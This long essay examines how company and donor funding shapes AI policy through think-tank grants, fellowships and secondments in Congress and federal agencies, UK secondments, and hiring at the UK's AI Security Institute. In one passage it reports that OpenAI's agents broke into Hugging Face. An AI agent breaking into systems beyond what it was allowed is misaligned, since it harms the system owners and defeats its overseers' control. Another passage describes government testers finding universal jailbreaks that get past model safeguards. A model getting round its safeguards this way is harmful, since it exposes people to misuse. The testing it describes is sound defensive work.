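When an agency issues a final rule, it publishes a discussion of the comments it received. The most important result for regulation is that, among companies that commented on the same rule, this discussion was closer to a company's own comment if one of its recent grantees had also commented. The difference was 16 per cent of a standard deviation, and how much the company had spent on lobbying the agency did not change it. At agencies that usually name commenters, a company whose grantee had commented was cited 33 per cent more often and was more than twice as likely to be named. Across all agencies, the citation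 effects were much smaller and some could have been due to chance.

Bertrand and colleagues compared comments with the agency's discussion of the rule because the rule's legal text is too short and technical for that comparison. An agency may discuss an argument at length in order to reject it. They conclude that a donor seems to get more of the regulator's attention, but leave open whether it gets the rule it wants.

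The study also cannot establish why the comments changed. Some non-profits may sell their support, as in Florida. Or a company may look for non-profits that already agree with it on a coming rule and give them enough money to comment. The researchers doubt that companies could consistently time their gifts so precisely, but they do not rule it out. They also could not observe phone calls, meetings, or gifts that companies and executives made without going through a foundation.

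Grants can mislead a regulator even if the more innocent explanation is correct. Suppose ten non-profits know about a subject, and five agree with the company while five disagree. Each can afford to comment on only two rules in five, so on average a regulator would hear from two on each side. If the company then pays for all five of its allies to comment, the regulator hears from five supporters and two opponents, although none of the non-profits has changed its view. Unless the regulator knows about the grants and allows for them, it would think that independent opinion favoured the company.

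This is close to Hall and Deardorff's account of lobbying as free labour, except that the recipient is a non-profit and the official does not see the subsidy. The companies' grants to non-profits that commented on the same rules came to roughly $251 million a year, or 47 per cent of what they spent lobbying the agencies in the study. Much of that money surely had ordinary charitable purposes. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, an earlier paper by Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020), estimated that 6.3 per cent of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated.

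Most of the 11,000 non-profits were not think tanks. Groups that do research or work on policy commented more often than the rest, and donations seemed to affect their commenting less, though that difference was marginally significant at best. The study is therefore better evidence about charities that a company recruits to comment on a particular rule than about institutes that publish on policy all year. Its data also end in 2016, before federal agencies were proposing much on AI.

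### How technology companies choose their researchers

The best-known attempt to count the scholarship a technology company has funded is *Google Academics Inc*. It identified 330 papers on policy questions of interest to Google, published between 2005 and 2017, whose authors had some link to Google funding. Google had funded the authors directly in 54 per cent of cases. In the rest, they worked for or were affiliated with a body that Google funded. About two-thirds of the papers did not disclose the funding. More than a third were about antitrust, and the largest number came out in 2012, when American and European authorities were investigating the company.

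Scholars on the list objected that they had never taken money from Google and were included only because they were connected with a centre that had. Google called the report misleading for the same reason, and pointed out that the group behind it would not name its own corporate funders, which included Google's rival Oracle. The objection is reasonable for the 46 per cent of papers without direct funding. The 2012 peak is also weaker evidence than it looks, because legal scholars write about antitrust when there is a big case, and the report did not compare the listed scholars with others writing in the same years. The report said that most of the papers supported Google's positions, but acknowledged that some criticised the company and some were serious work.

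In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) argue that company funding can skew research even if no one is dishonest. They describe "industrial selection", in which a company funds researchers whose methods and views already suit it, without interfering in their work. The money helps those researchers publish, which helps them get promoted, and in time they edit journals and review other people's papers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say something similar happened in heart medicine, where drug companies supported scientists whose methods tended to produce findings that drugs for irregular heartbeats were safe and effective.

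A company can also pay for sound research on a cause of harm other than its product. Coca-Cola funded research on the link between obesity and lack of exercise, which certainly exists. In technology, Bak-Coleman and colleagues point to research that focuses more on users than on platform design. Facebook argued in a study it produced that users' own choices did more than its algorithm to polarise them. Google, Facebook and Twitter funded or assisted research on labels and other prompts that discourage people from sharing false stories. Labels may work, but an official who wants to limit misinformation will find more studies of them than of the systems that decide what users see, partly because companies have rarely let outsiders study those systems.

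Companies can influence research by controlling access to data, as they can by funding it. For a large study of the 2020 American election, Meta, which owns Facebook, worked with academics who already had ties to it, and every experimental design needed its approval. The project's independent observer called this "independence by permission". Meta also introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the study period, which readers of the research learned about only later. In a newer project, four laboratories will get data on teenagers' use of Meta's platform but are not allowed to ask what the teenagers saw. Meta's internal research had linked harm to particular kinds of content, so the outside researchers cannot check the most worrying possibility, that such content is harming teenagers.

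Disclosure is poor here too. Meta's research blog lists more than a thousand recipients of its awards or fellowships, while a search of a publications database found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged Meta's funding. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, since one person may write several papers or none. Still, Bak-Coleman and colleagues also came across papers whose authors reported company funding but declared no competing interest.

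Bak-Coleman and colleagues support their argument with examples but do not estimate how much company money has changed what researchers know. Most of the examples concern social media. The case for applying the argument to AI is that AI companies also hold data that outside researchers need and also fund those researchers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues do not want to end cooperation with industry, because researchers cannot study some questions without a company's data.

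### OpenAI's fourteen grants

In April 2026 OpenAI published *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a set of proposals for spreading the benefits of advanced AI and preparing institutions for it. The company then offered money to people who would work on the proposals. More than 400 people and organisations responded, and OpenAI chose 14 projects, which it announced on 17 August in *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

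| Recipient | Subject |
|---|---|
| American Enterprise Institute, with the Urban Institute | How far AI might disrupt American jobs, and what to do at each level of disruption |
| Progressive Policy Institute | Benefits that follow workers from job to job |
| Tax Foundation | Taxation if income shifts from wages to profits |
| Abundance Institute | How US states can supply power to data centres |
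| Windfall Trust | National working groups on AI and economic policy |
| Centre for European Policy Studies | Who gains from AI-driven productivity in Europe |
| European Centre for International Political Economy | A "Right to AI" and wider ownership of productive assets |
| Instituto de Matemática Pura e Aplicada, Brazil | What research institutions need in order to use AI well |
| Hospital das Clínicas, University of São Paulo | A trial of AI for organising patient information |
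| Institute for Security and Technology | Detecting and responding to AI that improves itself out of control |
| Nuclear Threat Initiative | Sharing information across borders about AI and biological risks |
| Council on Strategic Risks | Training national security professionals in AI safety |
| Nanyang Technological University, Singapore | Simulating how households respond to government policies |
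| Yonsei University, South Korea | Measuring how well parliament oversees the government |

The 14 projects share $1 million in cash, an average of about $71,000 each, and up to $1 million in credits for using OpenAI's models. They last six months, and their results are due in 2027. The American Enterprise Institute has an annual budget of tens of millions of dollars, so an average grant would not make it very dependent on OpenAI. The same amount could matter more to a small group such as the Windfall Trust.

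Chalfant (2026), in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*, noted that the American recipients of OpenAI's funding came from across the political spectrum. They included the conservative American Enterprise Institute and its partner, the liberal Urban Institute. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told Chalfant that such organisations could be "laboratories of democracy".

OpenAI had more control over the questions. Its application rules, *Industrial Policy Grants* (2026), required each applicant to name a proposal from the April paper that the project would "develop, evaluate, or challenge". A think tank could argue against OpenAI's idea for a benefit or a tax, but it would still spend six months on a subject OpenAI had chosen. None of the 14 summaries is mainly about whether developers should pay for harm their models cause, how they use copyrighted work, or what chatbots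 do to children. OpenAI has no obligation to fund research on its own liability, and $1 million cannot cover everything. But if other companies fund research in the same way, think tanks will have money for some parts of AI policy and not for others.

Two of the projects examine a "Right to AI", a phrase that probably comes from OpenAI's paper, given the application rules. If officials start to use the phrase and cite either project, those citations may make it easy to trace from the company to government.

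OpenAI calls the recipients independent and says it wants them to challenge its assumptions. Neither the announcement nor the application rules specify whether OpenAI may see drafts, who decides on publication, or whether recipients must disclose the funding when they brief officials. The grant agreements may cover these points. The funding is public because OpenAI published the list of recipients, and the Progressive Policy Institute's *PPI in Semafor* (2026) reposted the news the day it appeared. However, a legislator who reads a finished report in 2027 may not know about the funding unless the report mentions it.

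The Centre for European Policy Studies, which convenes regulators and helped organise the drafting of the EU's code of practice, now has a grant from a company those regulators oversee. The grant funds a project on sharing the gains from AI, not on the code, so a direct conflict is unlikely.

Other developers have similar programmes. Google launched its Digital Futures Project in 2023 with a $20 million fund for think tanks and universities. The first recipients included Brookings, the Center for a New American Security and the Institute for Security and Technology, which now also receives money from OpenAI. Anthropic has offered grants of up to $50,000 since 2025 for research on AI's economic effects. OpenAI and Anthropic have put much of this money into research on the economy and work, subjects on which they can fund good research without inviting much criticism of their products.

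### Donors who want more attention to AI's dangers

The largest sums come from philanthropy. Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, gives away money mostly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has given about $7 billion and was on track to give $2 billion in 2026 (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Much of that goes to global health and animal welfare, but a single $36 million grant to the AI safety group Redwood Research in November 2025 was 18 times the value of all OpenAI's policy grants, including credits.

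Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) described how one donor provided tens of millions of dollars for researchers at institutions such as RAND, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Center for a New American Security, and also paid for fellows inside government. Critics told Politico that this funding could push catastrophic risks to the top of the agenda, crowd out other problems and help the leading AI companies.

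RAND is the clearest example of a possible link between such a grant and an official text. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND staff had helped draft President Biden's order on AI, which required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government. RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. The money may have contributed to RAND's role in the order, but it may not have been necessary. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had recently worked in the White House and had served on Schmidt's commission, so officials had reasons to ask for his advice regardless of who funded RAND.

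The donors have close ties to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and once shared a home with her brother Dario, the chief executive. Fortune (2025) reported that Karnofsky joined the company in early 2025. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site and not a strong source, he moved $500 million of his stake into a non-profit vehicle in November 2025.

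Future gifts could tie Coefficient and Anthropic closer still. According to a 2026 Fortune article on Anthropic's Claude Corps programme for non-profits, the company's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Anthropic was then worth $965 billion. Smith describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects it and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels for the new money. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that this money depends on Anthropic and OpenAI going public. Coefficient therefore has some reason to want AI companies to prosper and to stay on good terms with Anthropic's staff.

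Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". He said Coefficient did not have the same personal stakes as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI, and that it shared several interests with OpenAI's foundation. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked two outside groups to analyse the attack, one of which was Redwood. Coefficient, which has links to Anthropic, was thus supporting an investigation of Anthropic's main competitor. But OpenAI knew the field well and still chose Redwood, which suggests that it did not think the group was acting for a rival.

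Conservative media have pressed the accusation hardest. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, Washington Examiner, 17 September 2026) reported that organisations warning about AI's harms had the backing of Anthropic's allies. An earlier Examiner article, *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, examined the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays for journalists to work in newsrooms. Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, replied that the center "maintains strict editorial independence from all funders and donors" and that host newsrooms had complete autonomy. NBC told readers that one of Tarbell's funders was the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk.

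Tarbell also publishes Transformer, a news site on AI policy. Nathan Leamer, who runs the pro-industry group Build American AI, told the site that Transformer's funders were on "an ideological crusade to stop American leadership in AI". Transformer published his accusation in *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy*, which linked to a full list of the site's donors. Transformer has also written about its donors' connections. *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* lists ties between Anthropic's leaders and effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to give where evidence suggests they will do the most good, while noting that the Amodeis have distanced themselves from it. This is some evidence of independence, though one article can't show which stories the site's funding makes less likely.

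*The $43 Billion Machine*, a report by the advocacy group Bull Moose Project, makes the broadest claim. It describes donors around Anthropic and effective altruism as a $43 billion political and philanthropic machine. Donors have pledged but not yet spent about $37.8 billion of that. According to the report's summary, the network also supports left-of-centre causes in general, so the total does not show how much goes to AI policy. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a post on the technology blog Pixel Envy, called the *New York Post*'s coverage of the figures deceptive.

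Safety philanthropy resembles company funding in the way it selects people. If Coefficient can find researchers who already think AI could be catastrophic and give them ten years of steady support, it does not need to tell them what to conclude. Bak-Coleman and colleagues wrote their account of selection about industry, but it applies here too. Berger counts the effect on government as a benefit, since the people philanthropy trains are "the kinds of people who could then get hired by the regulators". In the Crawford-Sobel model, an adviser's bias makes it equally hard for an official to learn from the advice, whether that bias comes from profit or conviction.

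Company and donor funding differ in who gains from the advice. A developer that funds research on its own regulation saves money if the rules turn out lenient. Most safety donors want stricter rules, which would cost Anthropic and other developers money. Where the two sides disagree, safety groups give officials an opposing adviser, which is valuable in Krishna and Morgan's model. But a donor who owns Anthropic shares could profit from strict rules if they shut out smaller rivals, as in Stigler's theory.

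The 2024 dispute over California's SB 1047 offers rough evidence that AI safety groups were not speaking for Anthropic. The advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, a group with funding from Open Philanthropy, co-sponsored the bill. Anthropic asked the legislature to weaken it, in particular by removing penalties that could apply before any harm had occurred. However, the company later said that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, so the two sides were not far apart. Anthropic was also worth far less then than in 2026, so its founders had much less money to give away.

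Some think tanks take money from donors on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. The Center for a New American Security has had grants from Open Philanthropy and from Google, which opposed SB 1047. A think tank whose donors disagree can offend one and still have funding from the others, which may protect its independence better than a written promise. This protection doesn't extend to subjects that all its donors would rather avoid.

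## Secondments and privately funded fellowships in government

Donors who pay for policy research often pay for government staff as well. Officials may not read a think-tank report, but a fellow or secondee works in their office, drafts memos and answers colleagues' questions about AI. Governments accept fellows and secondees because they struggle to hire engineers on public salaries. Critics worry that the pay of these staff, or their next job, comes from someone with a stake in the rules.

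### Who pays and who gives the instructions

AI specialists reach government by several routes.

| Route | Who pays | Who directs the work | Main limit on the work | Usual next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company employee on leave or secondment | The government or the company | The host office | Conflict-of-interest rules that cover the company | Back to the company |
| Fellow with foundation money | A non-profit, from its donors' grants | The host office | Conflict law in agencies, ethics rules in Congress | Often government or a think tank |
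| Fellow with company money, through a scientific society | The society, from a pool of donations | The host office | Ethics rules in Congress | Government, research or industry |
| Researcher on loan from a university | The university, which the agency may repay | The agency | Conflict law | The university, or a longer government post |
| Permanent hire from an AI laboratory | The government | The government | Conflict law | A government career, or back to industry |

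The host office directs the work in every case, so critics who suspect outside influence have to look mainly at who pays the person's salary now and who may pay it later.

American agencies can borrow staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. A non-profit or university may keep paying someone who works temporarily for an agency, according to a letter from Grassley (2023), a Republican senator, to the White House science office. Most of this borrowing is routine. The National Science Foundation has used the law to bring in hundreds of scientists for a few years at a time (AIP, 2025). The government sometimes reimburses the employer. Georgetown University kept paying Ben Buchanan's salary after he joined the Biden administration, and the government repaid it each month, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*.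 His old research centre at Georgetown got almost all its money from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

A federal criminal law bars agency staff, including borrowed staff, from working on particular matters that affect their own finances, their employer's, or those of a company they have arranged to join. The law does not count the investments of their employer's donors, so a fellow paid by a non-profit can usually work on subjects in which a billionaire who funds the non-profit has money at stake.

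### Horizon fellows in Congress and the agencies

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit founded in 2022, trains people with knowledge of AI or biotechnology and pays them while they work in government or at a think tank. Open Philanthropy set up the fellowship and spent almost $3 million on its first group, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a page in a grants database, lists another $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

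In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised the findings. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young were helping the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, lead the Senate's work on AI, and each had such a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and for two of the committees drafting AI rules. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licensing AI developers, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

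That last case seems to fit Stigler's theory, since a licence can keep out new competitors. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly recommended licensing to Blumenthal's own subcommittee that May, so the senator did not need a fellow to learn what OpenAI wanted. Politico established where the fellows worked and who paid them, which shows that they had an opportunity to influence policy. Carpenter and Moss's standard would also require evidence that a fellow changed a draft, and a reason to think that the donor wanted the change.

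Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, answered critics who say such funding tilts Congress's attention towards AI's long-term dangers. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellows and their hosts choose the subjects, that Horizon takes no policy positions, and that it refuses money from donors who want particular policy outcomes. One early fellow helped run a federal programme that gave out free COVID tests and masks, work unrelated to AI risk. Horizon also says it does not screen applicants for ideology, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

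Even if all of this is true, the money could still affect what Congress works on. A senator who can get a free specialist in AI but not one in nursing-home care will probably do more on AI, as Hall and Deardorff's theory predicts. Applicants may also share some of the donors' concerns even if no one screens them for it.

Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, went further and accused "the AI industry" of inserting its staff into Congress. This does not describe Horizon well, because its link to industry is indirect. It says it accepts no corporate money, according to fundsforNGOs, but Open Philanthropy had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and Zwetsloot had worked there for a few months as a contractor. He also argued that some people who leave AI companies become their critics. Rae Moar, a fellow at a similar programme, TechCongress, fits his description.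 She used to build software-testing tools at Google and joined the Democratic staff of the House oversight committee in January 2026, with an interest in privacy and children's safety online.

Horizon is still growing. It offers fellows in its 2027 group $130,000 a year, up from $105,000 in 2023, and at least $190,000 to a new class of senior fellows who may lead teams, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). In 2023, Zwetsloot warned against paying fellows so much that they would later turn down a government salary. That has not been a problem so far, since more than 90 per cent of former fellows have gone on to full-time jobs in policy or government, so few are likely to be trying to win favour with an AI company. But "policy" includes think tanks, and a fellow who hopes to work at one may want to stay on good terms with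 its donors.

Some of the fellowship programmes also fund others. *HORIZON INSTITUTE FOR PUBLIC SERVICE*, from Impala, another grants database, records gifts from Horizon to TechCongress, the Federation of American Scientists and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). When an office takes fellows from several programmes, their funding may therefore be less varied than the programmes' names suggest.

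### AI companies and the AAAS fellows

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has sent scientists to work in Congress for decades. In 2023 it added six AI fellows, five of whom had doctorates in the field. One went to Senator Chuck Schumer's office. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35 per cent of the money, roughly enough to fund two of the six, according to The Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*, which summarises another Politico investigation. Foundations, other non-profits and individuals gave the rest. Federal agencies and scientific foundations pay for most of AAAS's other technology fellowships, and neither Google nor OpenAI had supported one before.

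Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising OpenAI, proposed the idea to the head of AAAS over dinner in July 2023, and the group was at work that autumn. Mundie said that he had acted on his own and had not discussed the plan with any company he worked for, though he did tell "friends", some of whose companies then contributed. Outsiders can rarely follow an idea from a private dinner to a congressional office, as they can here. But this idea was to give Congress more expertise, and nobody has traced any legislation back to it.

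Congressional staff said they lacked the money to hire such people themselves, and AAAS said that the companies had no say in whom it hired or where the fellows went. A company that cannot choose the fellow or the office cannot direct its money toward work on a particular bill. These safeguards do less about the fellows' own job expectations, because a computer scientist in her thirties knows that the five companies are among the best employers in her field, regardless of who pays her now.

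The Senate bars fellows from working on subjects in which the company or industry that pays for them has an interest, according to the Project on Government Oversight. The rule's effect on the AAAS group depends on who counts as the source of the money. It forbids the work AAAS created the group to do if the source is the five companies, but hardly applies if the source is AAAS. The same ambiguity protects Horizon, whose donors are mostly foundations rather than companies or industries. Senate supervisors must at least report who pays a fellow and how much. The House did not require disclosure when the watchdog and its allies asked it for a similar rule.

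The House Ethics Committee allows fellowships that mainly educate the fellow and give no "undue advantage to special interest groups". AAAS and Horizon can both cite the training they provide as evidence that their fellowships are educational. But lawmakers want these fellows mostly for what they already know, and a fellow with a doctorate in machine learning probably teaches the office more about AI than she learns there.

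AAAS has continued the approach. Its 2026–27 call for fellowship applications included an AI group for the legislative branch, according to Vanderbilt University's *STPF Application Is Now Open* (2025).

### Eric Schmidt and the White House science office

Eric Schmidt, who chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence until 2021, then helped to pay for staff in the Biden administration. His organisation Schmidt Futures is legally a company, and companies may not lend staff to the government under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, so it gave money to the Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit that could. The Tech Transparency Project counted at least 24 of the federation's fellows in federal posts, though Schmidt was one donor among several and few of the fellows had a known personal tie to him. One fellow with such a tie worked at the General Services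 Administration while also holding a job at Schmidt Futures.

The best-documented case is that of Marc Aidinoff, a former adviser to Joe Biden. In August 2021 an official at the White House science office wrote in an email that the Department of Energy had "secured Schmidt Futures as a funding source for Marc", according to Grassley, citing reports in Politico. Aidinoff spent six weeks as a fellow and later became the office's acting chief of staff. Rachel Wallace, then the office's general counsel, said that she and other lawyers there had noticed "a large number of staff with financial connections to Schmidt Futures", as quoted by The Daily Beast. She later filed a whistleblower complaint. Winters recounts that the lawyers also urged another staff member to withdraw from a fellowship funded by Schmidt Futures, so the office's internal checks had some effect.

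Schmidt Futures' *Statement on Science Funding* (2022) denied any undue influence, saying that the organisation was one of 20 contributors to a pooled fund, that a neutral body ran the fund, and that Schmidt Futures had no control over specific appointments. It added that Congress had underfunded the science office for decades and that the 1976 law creating the office tells its director to use outside help. The email appears to conflict with part of this defence because it ties Schmidt's money to a named person, but the two can be reconciled. Officials may have chosen Aidinoff first and then looked for someone to pay him. In that case, the donor did not choose him but did learn whose salary its gift paid.

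Schmidt also had investments that government decisions could affect, including Rebellion Defense, which sells AI to the military. The Tech Transparency Project points to a fellow who worked on AI and immigration at the federal immigration service, where Rebellion appeared to have contracts, but neither the watchdog nor Grassley cites a decision that a fellow influenced in Schmidt's favor. The fellow would not normally have had to step aside from matters affecting Rebellion, because the conflict-of-interest law does not cover donors' holdings.

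Even the ordinary rules on disclosure and conflicts of interest work only if someone enforces them. The Office of Government Ethics' *Ethics Program Inspection Report* (2025) on the science office found that about a third of the confidential financial disclosures it sampled from 2024 were late. The science office had failed to collect some for nine months or more, and two newcomers had unaddressed conflicts with their duties. The inspectors do not say whether either was a fellow. By 2025 every newcomer in the sample had filed on time. The science office had 21 full-time employees of its own but 128 people who had to file these forms, so it evidently relies heavily on people from elsewhere, many of them probably from other agencies.

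Todd Young, who had a Horizon fellow in 2023, has since proposed a check on such arrangements. In February, he and three colleagues from both parties introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). It would require inspectors general to report each year on who pays the temporary fellows that agencies use under the act. Fellows would have to certify that they will not perform functions reserved for government. The proposal covers agencies but not Congress, where Young's fellow worked.

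### Company staff in the US Tech Force and in Whitehall

In December 2025, the Trump administration announced the US Tech Force, a plan to hire about 1,000 engineers and other specialists, most of them early in their careers, for terms of up to two years. The government pays them, which removes the objection to outside salaries. Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and other partner companies offer training and mentors, and may nominate employees to take leave and serve as managers. The companies have also agreed to consider Tech Force members for jobs afterwards.

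The companies' influence, if any, would therefore come through members' next jobs. A manager on leave from Microsoft has an employer to return to, and the conflict law bars her from particular matters that affect it, such as a contract or a rule aimed at AI developers. A young engineer with no offer yet has no such restriction, although thirty possible employers may be watching his work. Most members will build software rather than write rules, but they will help agencies decide which AI systems to buy and how to use them. An agency that relies on one company's model may be slower to see the model's faults.

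British arrangements in 2025 and 2026 also put company-backed engineers to work mainly on public services. Meta gave $1 million to the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for AI research, so that engineers could spend a year in government from January 2026, building tools with openly available models. Meta was then the best-known American publisher of such models and had an interest in officials finding them safe and useful. That month, the government announced that Anthropic's engineers would work with civil servants on an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's main website. In both cases, officials get skills they would struggle to buy, and the company gets a prominent demonstration of its preferred technology.

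Britain's rules on outside jobs also apply to people on secondment to the civil service, except those who return to the employer that sent them and stay there for two years. The exception is sensible for ordinary secondments, since secondees need to be able to return to their employers. But it makes the rules weakest for the move that matters most here, from government to a company with an interest in the secondee's government work.

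### Patent examiners and their future employers

In a 2018 study, Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann tested whether US patent examiners favour firms that later hire them. Examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent, and many leave to join the firms that file applications on inventors' behalf. They compared how an examiner treated the firm that later hired her with how she treated other firms, and with how other examiners treated the same firm. These comparisons separate favouritism from leniency towards all firms and from the quality of the firm's applications.

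Patent examiners granted patents to their future employers at a rate more than a tenth higher than normal. For an examiner who would normally approve 60 applications in 100, that means at least six more patents. The firms might have hired examiners who already admired their work, so Tabakovic and Wollmann also looked at firms that had not hired the examiner but plausibly could have. They chose firms near the examiner's old university, since people often want to return to a place they know. Examiners were more lenient to those firms too, especially in years when firms were hiring. Later inventors cited the resulting patents less often, which suggests that the leniency let weaker inventions through.

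The hope of a private-sector job does not always make officials lenient. Ed deHaan and colleagues studied lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, who brought civil cases over misleading accounts. They found in 2015 that lawyers who later left for private firms had on the whole been tougher, probably because a good record in court was the best way to show employers their skills. They also found some signs that lawyers in Washington who went on to defend companies against the commission had been more lenient.

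The difference may depend on what a future employer values and can see. A law firm filing patents benefits directly from an easy examiner, while a firm hiring a courtroom lawyer wants someone who wins. An AI laboratory could want either, since its safety team might hire the tester who broke its model and its policy team might prefer the official who kept a rule flexible. So the patent study is a better guide to people who decide individual cases, such as whether to approve a product or open an investigation, than to a fellow who writes one memo among many. It also concerns jobs that examiners hoped to get, whereas the arguments about Horizon and Schmidt mostly concern money that fellows were already receiving.

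### Former laboratory staff at the AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute should be a good place to see whether hiring from industry mainly brings in knowledge. The Institute pays its technical staff far more than most civil servants earn and recruits heavily from the companies whose models it tests. Its senior hires have included Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. People also move easily among the organisations around it. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026*, a recruitment page from an AI policy research group, lists staff and former members with experience at the Institute, at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and at half a dozen think tanks.

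Despite these connections, the Institute has found weaknesses in the companies' systems. In September 2025 OpenAI said the Institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic said the same month that it had redesigned part of its defences because British and American government testers had found a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards on a wide range of forbidden subjects. That December the Institute reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

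This work requires people who know how the safeguards operate, and a regulator without them would have had to accept the companies' word. In Crawford-Sobel terms, the Institute does not need to interpret a company's vague statement that its model is safe, because its staff can try to disprove it. The results are also evidence against the simplest fear, that people from OpenAI or DeepMind will cover up for their former colleagues.

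They are weaker evidence against subtler kinds of influence. The companies give the Institute early access voluntarily, and a private report of a jailbreak helps them fix a product before criminals find the same flaw. A finding that a company would want to avoid, such as advice to delay a release, would be a harder test of independence, and the Institute has no power to enforce such advice. Outsiders also cannot yet repeat the patent study for the Institute, which would require knowing who tested each model, how severe the verdict was and where the tester went next.

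Staff who are skilled at studying a risk do not necessarily choose which risks to study. When ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, they said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech and would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyberattacks. They announced an agreement with Anthropic the same day. The narrower list suited the staff, many of whom had worked on those dangers in the laboratories. But elected ministers made the decision, and their own interest in security and economic growth explains it at least as well as the recruits' way of thinking does. The choice of subjects could even determine whom the Institute hires. A specialist in discrimination at work has little reason to apply to a body that has said it will not study the problem, so after a few years the Institute could have no one on its staff to argue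 for studying it again.

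## Which AI risks these channels bring forward and which they leave out

Ministers said in 2025 that Britain's AI Security Institute would not focus on bias, and the EU's code of practice that year left discrimination off the list of risks that developers must always assess. The institute and the code both still cover weapons and cyberattacks. Critics of AI policy give three partly contradictory explanations for omissions like these. Some blame talk of catastrophe, some blame talk of innovation and a race with China, and others blame the technical work that companies do in the name of safety.

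### Catastrophe and present harms

A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, told readers to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, critics of the AI industry, made a similar complaint in *Scientific American* that year. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) summarises the argument that speculation about future systems draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography, and that this suits technology companies.

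A House of Lords committee called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer threats such as cyberattacks, child abuse material and disinformation, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee did not rule out a catastrophe. The article argues that neither extinction nor the usual list of immediate harms adequately describes what AI may do in the global South. Its examples include Kenya, where misinformation was already a serious problem before chatbots.

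The distraction argument often comes with an accusation of regulatory capture that recalls Stigler: officials who fear a disaster may require a licence that only large firms can afford. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of companies whose accusations of capture "seem to serve their own interests", and cite statements by the investor Marc Andreessen, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and Yann LeCun, then at Meta. Hugging Face and Meta both relied on openly published models, which a licensing rule could have made harder to release.

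*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) goes through the argument that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms step by step and finds gaps in the reasoning. Talk of extinction coincided with hype and heavy investment, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both. More investment also would not necessarily stop anyone from working on bias. The paper concedes that executives who resist regulation while offering to regulate themselves could distract officials from present harms, but executives can make that offer without mentioning extinction.

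Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* argues that the quarrel between people who study AI's present harms and people who fear its future ones draws attention away from the companies lobbying against regulation in general. Its examples include IBM's AI Alliance, which sponsored events at Davos, and Meta's large team of lobbyists.

The two official lists are the best support for the distraction argument, since extreme dangers stayed on them while discrimination was dropped. But Google and Microsoft had asked for the change to the EU code, and either company could want one fewer obligation without believing that AI threatens extinction. Although the omission is well documented, any role that talk of catastrophe played in it is a guess.

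### Innovation and the race with China

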